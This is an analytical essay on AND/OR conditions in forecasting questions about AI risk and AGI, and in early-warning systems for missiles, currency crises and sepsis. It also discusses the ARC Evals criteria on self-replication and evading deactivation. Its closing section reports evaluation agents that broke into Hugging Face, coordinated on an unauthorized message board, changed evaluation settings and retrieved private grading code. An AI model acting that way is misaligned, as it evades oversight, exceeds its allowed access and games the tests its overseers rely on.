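The institute's other study, by Rosenberg and colleagues, brought together 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. They spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 debating the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. Their main task was to find questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds. They made quick forecasts on 33 candidates and more careful ones on four questions.

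The question that did most to bring the sides together was an AND. For a yes by the end of 2030, ARC Evals, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, or a similar project, must conclude that the most advanced models can do all of the following:

1. devise effective strategies for replicating themselves autonomously;
2. effectively acquire resources;
3. successfully evade deactivation when operating "in the wild".

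Somebody also has to run the tests and reach that conclusion, which is an unnumbered condition. If a model had all three abilities but nobody had tested it properly, the answer would still be no.

The median skeptic gave the question a 1% chance of a yes, and the median worried participant gave it 25%. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a worried participant, one of the two versions of this question was the best at narrowing their disagreement. No other question was best for more than seven pairs.

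The narrowing would still be small for a typical pair. Blake, a skeptic, put the risk at 0.2%, while Yael, who was worried, put it at 22.9%.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would widen the gap between them, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. All of the expected narrowing comes from a no. Rosenberg and colleagues give the expected reduction as 5.35%, or 1.22 percentage points. The percentage is correct for disagreement measured with KL divergence, but they seem to have applied it to the 22.7-point gap to get the figure in points. Weighting the two future gaps directly, with their combined 22% chance of a yes, gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, a reduction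 of 1.0 points, or about 4.5%.

The narrowing depends on the no, and under AND, Yael had to give one number for a no that could mean different things. It could mean that years of testing found nothing dangerous, which ought to reassure her. It could also mean that models can replicate and acquire resources but can't quite avoid being switched off.

The third condition looks like the hardest because it requires a model to succeed at avoiding deactivation outside the laboratory, while a model can meet the first by devising a good plan. One worried participant, alias Wesley, complained that the forecast "varies massively with what exactly is required to trigger 'resist shutdown'". A skeptic called James complained of nearly the opposite, that models might pass all three parts "only barely", without being able to improve themselves or having any tendency to harm people.

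The worried group also disagreed about what a yes would show. Some members thought it would mean dangerous AI was arriving sooner. Others found it mildly reassuring that evaluators had caught the problem by 2030, and their median estimate after a yes was 25%, the same as at the start of the project. Separate answers on each ability wouldn't resolve that disagreement, but they would stop a model with two of the three from counting as good news.

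## Bundled questions in forecasting tournaments

The ARC Evals question had a fixed deadline, but forecasting platforms also ask *when* something will happen. For those questions, the choice of AND or OR changes the date. An AND question resolves yes when its last condition is met, and an OR question when its first is met. If AI passes four tests, one each in 2023, 2024, 2026 and 2034, a question that requires all four resolves yes in 2034, one that requires any of them resolves yes in 2023, and one that requires at least three resolves yes in 2026.

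Suppose four independent conditions each have a 50% chance of holding by some date. The chance that all four hold is 0.5⁴, or 6%, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. The table shows both chances for earlier and later dates.

| Chance of each condition | All four | At least three | At least two | Any one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.06% | 1.4% | 12% | 50% |
| 50% | 6% | 31% | 69% | 94% |
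| 84% | 50% | 88% | 99% | 99.9% |

If four conditions are independent and equally likely, an AND question doesn't reach even odds until each condition is about 84% likely, so its median date is later than that of any single condition. Conditions about AI are rarely independent, because the same general progress helps with all of them, and this narrows the gap between the AND and OR probabilities. If all four were certain to be met on the same day, and each had a 50% chance of being met by a given date, the AND and OR questions would both have a 50% chance by that date.

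### Metaculus's two questions about general AI

Since 2020, Metaculus has asked when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear, and when the first "general" one will. People often quote the median answers as forecasts of AGI. Both questions require a single system to meet four conditions. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* describes the conditions for weakly general AI, which a typical college-educated person is supposed to find easy:

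1. pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a program from a person, of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize;
2. score at least 90% on a version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense by asking, for example, what a pronoun refers to;
3. reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
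4. learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

The conditions for general AI, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies from Metaculus, are harder:

1. pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges are trying to unmask the computer;
2. assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions;
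3. score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects;
4. solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first try.

The system must also be "unified", meaning integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question or report its progress while building the Ferrari. Four specialist programs joined together would not qualify. The requirement also means that the question can resolve later than the date on which the last of the other conditions is first met. If one company's robot builds the Ferrari and another company's model passes the exams, the question remains unresolved because no single system has done both.

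### Which conditions are slow

AI reached the scores required on the two written tests for weakly general AI early. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, above the 600 needed for the 75th percentile in 2016. Two months later, Google reported that PaLM 2 scored about 91% on Winogrande, a large version of the Winograd challenge. But the SAT condition also limits the training data, and companies don't publish enough detail about their training data for anyone to check whether a model meets that limit.

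Whether the Turing test condition has been met is more debatable. In 2025, Jones and Bergen reported that people who chatted by text for five minutes with both a human and GPT-4.5 judged the model to be the human 73% of the time. Those judges were students and paid online participants, but Metaculus's administrators interpret the Loebner condition as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. Smith (2026) reports in *The Threshold of Weak AGI* that Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, considers three of the markers met.

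The remaining condition is *Montezuma's Revenge*, which earlier systems learned to play well, but only after far more than 100 hours of play. Current models may learn much faster. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games without instructions, using a setup that preserved its reasoning between moves. It needed fewer actions than the median human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't require split-second jumps, so this result doesn't prove that Astra could explore the 24 rooms. It does suggest that the delay may now depend as much on whether anyone runs the test as on what AI can do.

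Even interested forecasters disagree about which condition will take longest to meet. In the comments on Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader claimed that only the Turing test and unification remained, and that the Turing test was trivial. Another replied that no system had solved *Montezuma's Revenge* to the required standard.

In the general AI question, assembling the model Ferrari will probably be the last condition met, because it requires dexterous robot hands as well as a clever AI system. A single demonstration would be enough, but robotics companies have little commercial reason to stage one.

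The exam condition requires a minimum average score and at least 75% in every subject, including virology. AI has met the requirement for the average. Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, and *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes scores above 90% as normal for current models. The virology requirement is harder to meet because many of the questions are flawed. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, checked 100 of them by hand and found errors in 57. The official answer was wrong in about a third of the sample, so a system that knew all the virology would score below 75% unless it had memorized the mistakes.

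Ten leading models from 2023 and 2024 roughly fit this prediction, scoring between 55% and 60% on all the virology questions but between 86% and 93% on those without errors. An honest expert might therefore fail a condition that appears to require only modest competence.

The Metaculus question is somewhat flexible because its AND criteria are part of a larger OR condition. It can be resolved by a direct demonstration, a confident and credible statement from the developers that their system can meet the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. Those three voters could decide to overlook a faulty answer key, but forecasters would also have to predict whether they would.

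### How the forecasts moved

The median date for weakly general AI at first moved earlier. In October 2022 it was 2028, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* In 2023 it was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the median in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

The median on Metaculus then moved later, reaching June 2028. By mid-2026 it was September 2027, 20 months later than the 2023 forecast. In Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), the median for general AI was April 2030 in February 2025 and November 2030 in mid-2026. Both questions were still open then. The mid-2026 forecasts may predate the release of GPT-6 Astra in September, so the medians could since have moved to earlier dates.

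Surprisingly, these dates moved later between 2023 and 2026, even though AI improved greatly. The slowest-condition rule may explain this. In 2020 all the conditions were unmet, so progress on any of them was good reason to expect the whole bundle sooner. Once AI could do the written tests, further progress on them no longer mattered, and the forecast depended on the video game and model car conditions and on whether somebody would arrange a demonstration. The medians alone can't confirm this explanation, because they would also have moved later if forecasters had simply been too optimistic in 2023.

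Another Metaculus forecast supports it, though. Forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI about 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Adding medians is not strictly valid, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Even so, superintelligence could come before general AI only if "general AI" here means something like an AI that has built the Ferrari.

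### Whether to treat them as AGI dates

The best argument for these questions is that the alternatives are vaguer. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there." AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test. Metaculus's criteria are written down, and AI companies can't adjust them to suit their latest products. Requiring four very different skills also excludes systems that excel at only one.

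Critics reply that the checklist can be met too early or too late. A comment on *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, a set of forecasts from a group of experienced forecasters, makes both points about adversarial Turing tests. Judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had transformed the economy or become able to take over the world. Or an AI might fool every judge but have little economic effect, perhaps because of regulation or cost. Ånestrand's *Forecasting AGI* adds that a system could pass every test and still be unable to replace human workers because it can't act on its own over long periods. Other critics note that a developer could train one language model on each of the weak tasks in turn, which would satisfy the rule about unification without making the model more general.

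Forecasters may also be answering different questions. Some go through the conditions one by one, while others probably respond to the word "general" in the title. If many do the latter, the median may be a better forecast of AGI than the criteria would suggest, but a worse forecast of when the question will resolve. The median doesn't show how many forecasters are in each group.

These dates were a reasonable stand-in for general progress while AI was far from meeting any of the conditions. Now that AI can do the written parts, the dates mostly reflect when forecasters expect it to meet the remaining conditions. One of these, assembling a model car, is a poor indicator of how dangerous AI will be in 2028.

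The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed a test, which AGI Society also discusses, that is less exposed to this problem. It has ten tasks, and success on at least eight counts as strong evidence of generality, so two badly chosen tasks could not prevent a positive result. If each task independently had a 90% chance of success by some date, the chance of success on all ten would be 35%, but the chance of success on at least eight would be 93%.

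### When a prize or benchmark disappears

Each condition that uses a named survey, benchmark, prize or organization also depends on that source still existing when the question resolves. If each source has a 1% chance of disappearing in any year, one source has a 78% chance of surviving 25 years, but four independent sources have only a 37% chance of all surviving.

Missing sources tend to obscure yes answers to AND questions, because a yes requires every condition to be confirmed, while one confirmed failure is enough for a no. The reverse is true of OR questions, where one confirmed success is enough for a yes but a no requires confirmation that every condition failed. If the criteria treat a missing result as a failure, one defunct source can force an AND question to resolve no even if AI systems met every condition.

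Metaculus's question about weakly general AI, which opened in early 2020, was tied to the Loebner Prize, a contest that had just ended. Hugh Loebner launched the contest in 1990. It gave an annual award to the most humanlike chatbot and reserved a silver medal for the first program that judges could not tell from a person in text conversation. No program ever won silver. Loebner died in 2016, and in 2019 the organizers replaced the judges with public voting and dropped the human competitors, which made the silver test impossible to run. The contest then stopped.

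The condition can still be met without the silver prize, because the criteria require a test "of the type that would win" it. But somebody must decide what type of test that was. Metaculus's administrators looked at old transcripts, saw that judges had asked the chatbots Winograd questions, and concluded that the test should be adversarial. That reading is sensible, but someone who remembered the contest's gentler conversations could have reached a different one.

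The College Board has also replaced the paper SAT with a shorter digital test, but the SAT condition is still usable because its criteria specify an exam from around 2015 to 2020. The ARC Evals question accepted "a similar project", which would also have covered the organization's name change to METR.

Benchmarks can fall out of use because AI has become too good at them. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, reports in *MMLU Pro* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 92.4% on a harder successor to MMLU. The company no longer runs this benchmark on new releases because scores have stopped rising. An indicator question that relied on these results would lose its source just as the models became most capable. APPS, a programming benchmark, has the same problem because developers now mostly report results on newer ones.

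A data source can disappear for reasons unrelated to a question's subject. Bosse and colleagues annulled three questions, one of them because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. They also found that AI agents may not notice when a source is missing. Three copies of an agent based on Gemini 3 Pro resolved 1,499 questions and would have annulled none of them, because the agents tended to trust search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. A platform that relied on such agents might resolve questions that should have been annulled.

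### People overestimate AND and underestimate OR

So far, the forecasters' probabilities have been taken at face value. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people are bad at judging combinations.

Maya Bar-Hillel tested this in 1973 by offering people a choice between bets. One bet paid out if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another paid out if they drew red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, replacing the marble each time. Most people preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning was only 48% (0.9⁷). When the alternative was to draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, most preferred the single draw, although the seven tries had a 52% chance. People seem to start from the probability of one draw and not adjust it enough.

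The same habit would distort forecasts about AI. If four independent conditions each have an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all four hold is only 41%. If each has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one holds is 34%. A forecaster whose estimates stayed close to the individual probabilities would overestimate the chance of a yes on AND questions and underestimate it on OR questions.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people make a more basic mistake, which is to judge a combination to be more likely than one of its parts. They named this the *conjunction fallacy*. In their most famous experiment, published in 1983, people read about Linda, who is outspoken and very bright, and who cared about discrimination and social justice as a student. Of 142 students, 85% thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she was a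 bank teller. The combination can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Another of their experiments is closer to an indicator question. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked one group of professional analysts to estimate the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group to estimate the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the combination. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the less likely combination feel more likely.

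Critics have argued that the Linda problem mostly tests how people understand words. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, and "probable" can mean "plausible" in everyday speech. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer added that "and" doesn't always mean logical AND. For example, if you invite friends and colleagues to a party, you expect people who are only one or the other. In 1988, Klaus Fiedler reduced the error rate from 91% to 22% by asking for frequencies, specifically how many out of 100 people like Linda fit each description. Tversky and Kahneman had seen a similar improvement. Hertwig and Kahneman later ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as referee, and found that the error could persist even with frequencies, depending on the exact wording.

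The objections about wording are strong against the Linda problem but weaker against the Polish example, because each analyst saw only one question and had no neighboring option to confuse them. People on a forecasting platform also see a bundled question this way, with the whole scenario and no separate question about its parts. Thinking in frequencies can help, because forecasters will find it harder to call a three-part disaster likely after imagining 1,000 futures and removing those in which any part fails.

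### AI forecasters make some of the same mistakes

AI systems now compete with people in forecasting tournaments. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one finished 33rd of 1,130 in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, although it was also 33rd among the 54 who had answered most of the questions.

Researchers can test an AI forecaster's logic without waiting for events. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) asked models whether anyone would be revived from long-term cryopreservation before 2200, and then whether nobody would. The two probabilities should add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this to a larger set of rules, including one that links AND and OR:

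P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

Suppose a model gives 40% to A, 30% to B, 20% to both and 60% to either. The first two probabilities should add up to the same total as the last two, but the totals are 70% and 80%. If the model traded bets that pay $1 at these prices, a trader could buy the bets on A and B from it for 70 cents and sell it the bets on "both" and "either" for 80 cents. Each pair pays $2 if both events happen, $1 if only one does and nothing if neither does, so the payouts cancel and the trader keeps 10 cents. Paleka and colleagues use this kind of guaranteed profit to measure how inconsistent a forecaster is, and found that more consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately.

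Newer results appear to conflict. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models did very well at giving an outcome at least as much probability as any outcome that implies it. But *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes incoherence as "the rule rather than the exception". It gives the example of a forecaster who assigns a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one percentage point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five.

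The likely reason is that the questions were asked differently. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* is about models that receive a separate request for each event, so they answer each one without seeing their other answers. The earlier tests compared outcomes within a single event, where a model may see the alternatives side by side. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests models both with separate requests and within one chat, and treats consistency within one chat as the easier standard. A practical precaution is to show an AI forecaster the bundle and its parts together, as one would with a person.

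A forecast can pass these checks and still be inaccurate. If two independent conditions each have a 50% chance, a model that gives 45% to AND and 55% to OR satisfies the rule above exactly, but the correct answers are 25% and 75%. The model avoids the Linda mistake because it rates AND as less likely than either condition, but it still makes Bar-Hillel's mistake of overestimating AND and underestimating OR.

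### Very unlikely questions barely test skill

Tournaments usually reward accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term on the right is unavoidable, and the second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. A forecaster who gives 3% to an event with a 1% chance receives a penalty of 0.02², or 0.0004. A forecaster who gives 60% to an event with a 20% chance has also overestimated it by a factor of three, but receives a penalty of 0.16, 400 times as much.

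| True chance | Forecast | Expected cost (Brier) | Questions needed to detect the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 0.16 | about 16 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.0004 | about 400 |

The last column shows the number of independent questions needed for the expected gap between this forecaster and a perfect one to reach twice its standard error. Only about four of the 400 unlikely questions would resolve yes, so the comparison would depend on those few events. The outcomes of AI risk questions also tend to be correlated, so even more questions would be needed.

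Ordinary tournaments contain few questions with near-certain answers. About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve yes, according to Bosse and colleagues, who planned to discard any question with a forecast below 2% or above 98% as trivial but kept them because there were so few. The probability of a long conjunction about an AI disaster could easily fall below 2%. Somebody who answered 0% to every question with a 1% chance would have an average Brier score only 0.0001 worse than somebody who answered 1%, without having thought about any of the questions.

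The logarithmic score, on which VOI is based, is stricter. Forecasting 3% when the true chance is 1% would add an average penalty of 0.013 bits, and the penalty would be infinite if an event happened after a forecast of 0%. But using a stricter score doesn't produce more yes answers to learn from. A superforecaster's record on ordinary questions is good evidence of general judgment, but much weaker evidence that they can tell a 1% chance from a 3% one. That difference matters for an indicator question because the maximum relative risk is 100 at 1% but only 33 at 3%.

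## Early-warning systems: one alarm or several

Forecasters estimate how likely a disaster is, but someone else has to decide how to respond. For decades, people who watch for missile attacks, currency crashes and blood infections have had to decide whether one warning sign is enough or several are needed. Their records show the drawbacks of each choice.

Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, sorts an alarm's results into four cells: correct alarms, false alarms, missed crises, and calm periods with no alarm.

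| | Danger | No danger |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A: correct alarm | B: false alarm |
| No alarm | C: missed danger | D: correct silence |

*Sensitivity* is A/(A + C), the share of dangerous cases in which the alarm sounds. *Specificity* is D/(B + D), the share of harmless cases in which it stays silent. An alarm that always sounds has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity, so neither figure is very informative without the other.

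Suppose that two independent sensors each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and that danger is present on 100 of 10,000 occasions.

| Rule | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors (AND) | 81 | 19 | 25 | 77% |
| One sensor alone | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Either sensor (OR) | 99 | 1 | 965 | 9% |

Compared with a single sensor, AND nearly doubles the missed dangers and OR nearly doubles the false alarms.

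### When to act on an alarm

The better rule depends on what the two mistakes cost. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a missed one, and p the probability of danger given everything the sensors show. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, because the action is wasted if there is no danger. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. Acting is therefore cheaper when pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

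p > F / (F + M)

Both costs are relative to making the right choice. In the earlier example of a precaution that costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 30, F is 1 and M is 29, so the threshold is again 3.3%.

The rule also determines whether to use AND or OR, since the two differ only when the sensors disagree. In the example, exactly one sensor sounds on 18 dangerous occasions and about 940 safe ones, so the probability of danger in those cases is 1.9%. If missing a danger is more than about 52 times as bad as a false alarm, one sensor should be enough to trigger the alarm. Otherwise, the alarm should require both.

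One system can need several thresholds, because responses to the same alarm differ in how much harm they can do. Weak evidence can justify waking a colleague but not launching a missile.

### Nuclear warning needs two kinds of sensor

The American system for detecting missile attacks has long relied on two physical effects. Satellites detect the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile itself. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes this "dual phenomenology" as an important cross-check on ambiguous data. Something on the ground that glows like a rocket may be mistaken for one in satellite data, but it won't look like a missile on radar.

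But confirmation takes time. A land-based missile from the Soviet Union would have arrived about 30 minutes after launch, and one from a submarine could have arrived sooner. Radar would have detected the land-based missiles several minutes after the satellites did.

The military dealt with this by matching the response to the evidence. At the time of the report, there were three levels of emergency conference:

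1. In a missile display conference, duty officers evaluated unusual data.
2. In a threat assessment conference, more senior people joined and could take early steps to protect American forces.
3. In a missile attack conference, the president joined.

Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America, about seven a day in total. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference, and there had never been a missile attack conference. The first level was therefore very sensitive, and the later ones filtered out its false alarms.

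The filter had a serious test on June 3, 1980. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. But the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no plausible pattern of attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. Within minutes, the staff concluded that the data were wrong. A faulty chip in a communications device had been replacing some zeros in a routine message with 2s.

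The sensors had worked, but the equipment that passed on their results was faulty. Staff could recognize the fault because the command posts also received some data directly from the sensors. In November 1979, a technician caused another false alarm by putting a training tape of a large Soviet attack into a warning computer. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the radar sites reported that they weren't seeing an attack. If every report passes through the same computer, requiring two sensors to agree doesn't protect against a fault in that computer.

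Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had instructions to alert the crews on *any* indication of an attack, which is an OR rule. Afterwards, under most conditions, the officer first had to compare the processed warning with data directly from the sensors.

Later instructions apply the same reasoning about the harm from errors to different kinds of attack. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) describes a 2011 US Strategic Command document, which newer instructions may have replaced. Warnings of a strategic attack on North America had to be unambiguous, because a mistake could start a nuclear war. For shorter-range missiles fired at troops in the field, commanders wanted the fastest possible report and accepted more false ones, because soldiers lose little by taking cover unnecessarily.

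Operators of the system for those shorter-range missiles normally had to take two actions to send a warning, such as pressing a button twice. In a crisis or war, a site commander could reduce this to one. That makes sense when weighing missed dangers against false alarms, because danger is more likely at such times. If danger were present on 10% of occasions in the two-sensor example instead of 1%, an alarm from only one sensor would mean a 17% chance of danger, and acting on it would be worthwhile if a missed danger were only five times as bad as a false alarm.

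These records contain a lot of evidence about false alarms and almost none about missed attacks, because no attack has occurred. Hart and Goldwater worried about this and asked whether staff who were good at rejecting bad data would have recognized a real attack if stray data had come just before it. Anyone who designs a warning system for AI catastrophes will likewise find false alarms easy to count but will mostly have to guess at the system's sensitivity.

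### Currency crises: counting the signals

Economists have had more crises to learn from. *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises* (Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart, 1998) proposed a system that tracks many economic measures, such as exports and the real exchange rate. When one of them crosses a threshold, the system treats this as a warning that a currency crisis may follow within 24 months.

They chose each threshold to minimize the *noise-to-signal ratio*. In terms of the four cells, this is

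[B/(B + D)] / [A/(A + C)]

or the share of calm months with a signal, divided by the share of pre-crisis months with one. It is the likelihood ratio from the earlier sections turned upside down, so lower is better, and an indicator with a ratio of 1 is useless. The thresholds are percentiles of each country's own history. Edison, who tried to replicate the system at the US Federal Reserve, gives the example of foreign currency reserves: the worst 10% of months begins at a loss of about 50% in Mexico but only 9% in Thailand.

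An indicator can have a low noise-to-signal ratio and still be a poor alarm. One that signals in 2% of pre-crisis months and 0.2% of calm ones has a ratio of 0.1. Another that signals in 60% and 12% has a worse ratio, 0.2, but catches thirty times as many pre-crisis months. The ratio also doesn't account for how much harm missed crises and false alarms do. In an expanded version of the system, Edison found that the real exchange rate had the best ratio but ranked only 15th by the share of crises it signaled at least once. More than half of the thresholds ended up at the strictest level the search allowed, which suggests that a wider search would often have chosen thresholds that signal even more rarely.

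The next problem was how to combine the indicators. Kaminsky (2000), in *Currency and Banking Crises*, studied 76 currency crises and 26 banking crises in 20 countries, and found that almost none followed a single bad shock. For each month, she counted how many indicators had signaled in that month or the previous eight. More than eight had signaled in 30% of the months leading up to a currency crisis, while eight or more had signaled in at most 7% of calm months.

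If a government set its alarm at a count of more than eight, an alarm would mean at least a 64% chance of a currency crisis within two years, compared with about 29% across all months in the data. But the alarm would miss 70% of the months that came within two years before a crisis. A finance minister who could respond cheaply, for instance by building up reserves, should probably act on a lower count.

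Kaminsky compared four ways of combining signals: a plain count, a count that gave extreme signals double weight, the count over nine months, and a sum that weighted each signal by the inverse of its noise-to-signal ratio. The weighted sum gave the best forecasts overall for both kinds of crisis. This fits the earlier result for sensors of unequal quality, except that the ideal weights there were logarithms. A signal with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.2 gets four times the weight of one with a ratio of 0.8 in Kaminsky's index, but would get about seven times as much with logarithmic weights.

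The index did well on some of the Asian crises of 1997, which came after the data used to build it. Thailand's estimated chance of a currency crisis rose from 20% in 1995 to about 100% in 1997, and about 70% of the indicators were signaling there before the collapse. In Indonesia few indicators looked abnormal, and the estimate hardly moved before the currency crashed. The successes slightly overstate how well the index could predict crises, because Kaminsky added short-term foreign debt to the list of indicators after the Asian crisis had shown its importance.

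Edison found that the system often missed crises or predicted ones that didn't happen, and recommended using it as a diagnostic tool alongside ordinary monitoring of each country.

### Sepsis: two or more of four

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection. From the early 1990s, doctors diagnosed severe sepsis with a rule that joined three conditions with AND. The patient had to have an infection, at least one failing organ, and at least two of four signs of inflammation, which were based on temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cells.

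Kaukonen and colleagues (2015), in *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria in defining severe sepsis*, tested the last condition on records from 172 intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand. They found 109,663 patients with both infection and organ failure. Of these, 13,278 (12.1%) had fewer than two of the signs, so the rule excluded them.

In the last year of the study, 9.3% of those patients died, compared with 18.3% of the patients who met the rule. The rule did pick out a group at higher risk, but a doctor would hardly want to ignore the patients it left out.

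The cutoff at two signs was also arbitrary. After adjustment for other differences between patients, each extra sign raised the odds of death by about 13%, with no jump between one sign and two. Two patients who were almost equally ill could therefore receive different diagnoses because one had one sign and the other had two.

A rule can miss real cases and still give many false alarms. *Incidences of community onset severe sepsis, Sepsis-3 sepsis, and bacteremia in Sweden* covers 2,072 adults with an infection, of whom 429 had severe sepsis. Of the severe cases, 380 had at least two signs, a sensitivity of 89%. But so did 1,201 of the other 1,643 patients, so the specificity was only 27%. A yes raised the chance of severe sepsis from 21% to 24%, and a no lowered it to 10%. The answer had a POM of about 2.4%.

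Specificity was also poor among hospital patients in general. *Systemic inflammatory response syndrome criteria and the prediction of hospital mortality* cites research in which about half or more of the patients on ordinary wards met the rule at some point during their stay. Many conditions cause fever or a fast pulse, and often both.

*Recent advances in understanding and managing sepsis* argues that doctors should stop using the yes-or-no inflammation criterion to define sepsis. The newer definition, Sepsis-3, adds up points for how badly each organ is working, with a cutoff at two. This keeps more detail, but one easily met condition can still be enough to reach the cutoff. In the Swedish study, 805 of the 1,299 patients who met the new definition had trouble only with their lungs.

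### The Hugging Face break-in

Governments have also begun to write triggers for AI incidents, and those triggers can be tested against an event from July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. According to an OpenAI statement that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, five agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

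California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Any one of four kinds of incident qualifies (an OR condition), but each kind has more than one criterion, all of which must be met (an AND condition).

| Kind of incident | What it requires | Did the break-in qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised weights | Someone accesses, changes or steals an advanced model's weights without authorization, AND this causes death or bodily injury | No known injury |
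| Catastrophe | One incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people OR does over $1 billion of property damage, AND the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, OR carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, OR evaded control | The conduct fits, but not the known damage |
| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a model, AND this causes death or bodily injury | Probably lost control, but no known injury |
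| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, AND this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, AND it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe | Arguable on all three |

A model's *weights* are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone who steals them can run a copy.

The break-in does not meet the criteria in the first three rows because it is not known to have injured anyone or caused anything like a billion dollars of damage. Yet an attack by hundreds of agents outside their developer's control is close to what the law's drafters were worried about.

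The remaining condition is deception. A secret message board and altered evaluation settings look like ways of getting around controls, though a lawyer could argue that breaking rules is different from deceiving anyone. The exemption for evaluations is harder to apply. It sensibly spares researchers who deliberately provoke a model into lying from filing a report whenever they succeed. OpenAI had reason to expect hacking because it was testing the agents' hacking ability, but if "such behavior" in the exemption means only deception, the exemption wouldn't apply. A developer that read the phrase more broadly could conclude that it had nothing to report.

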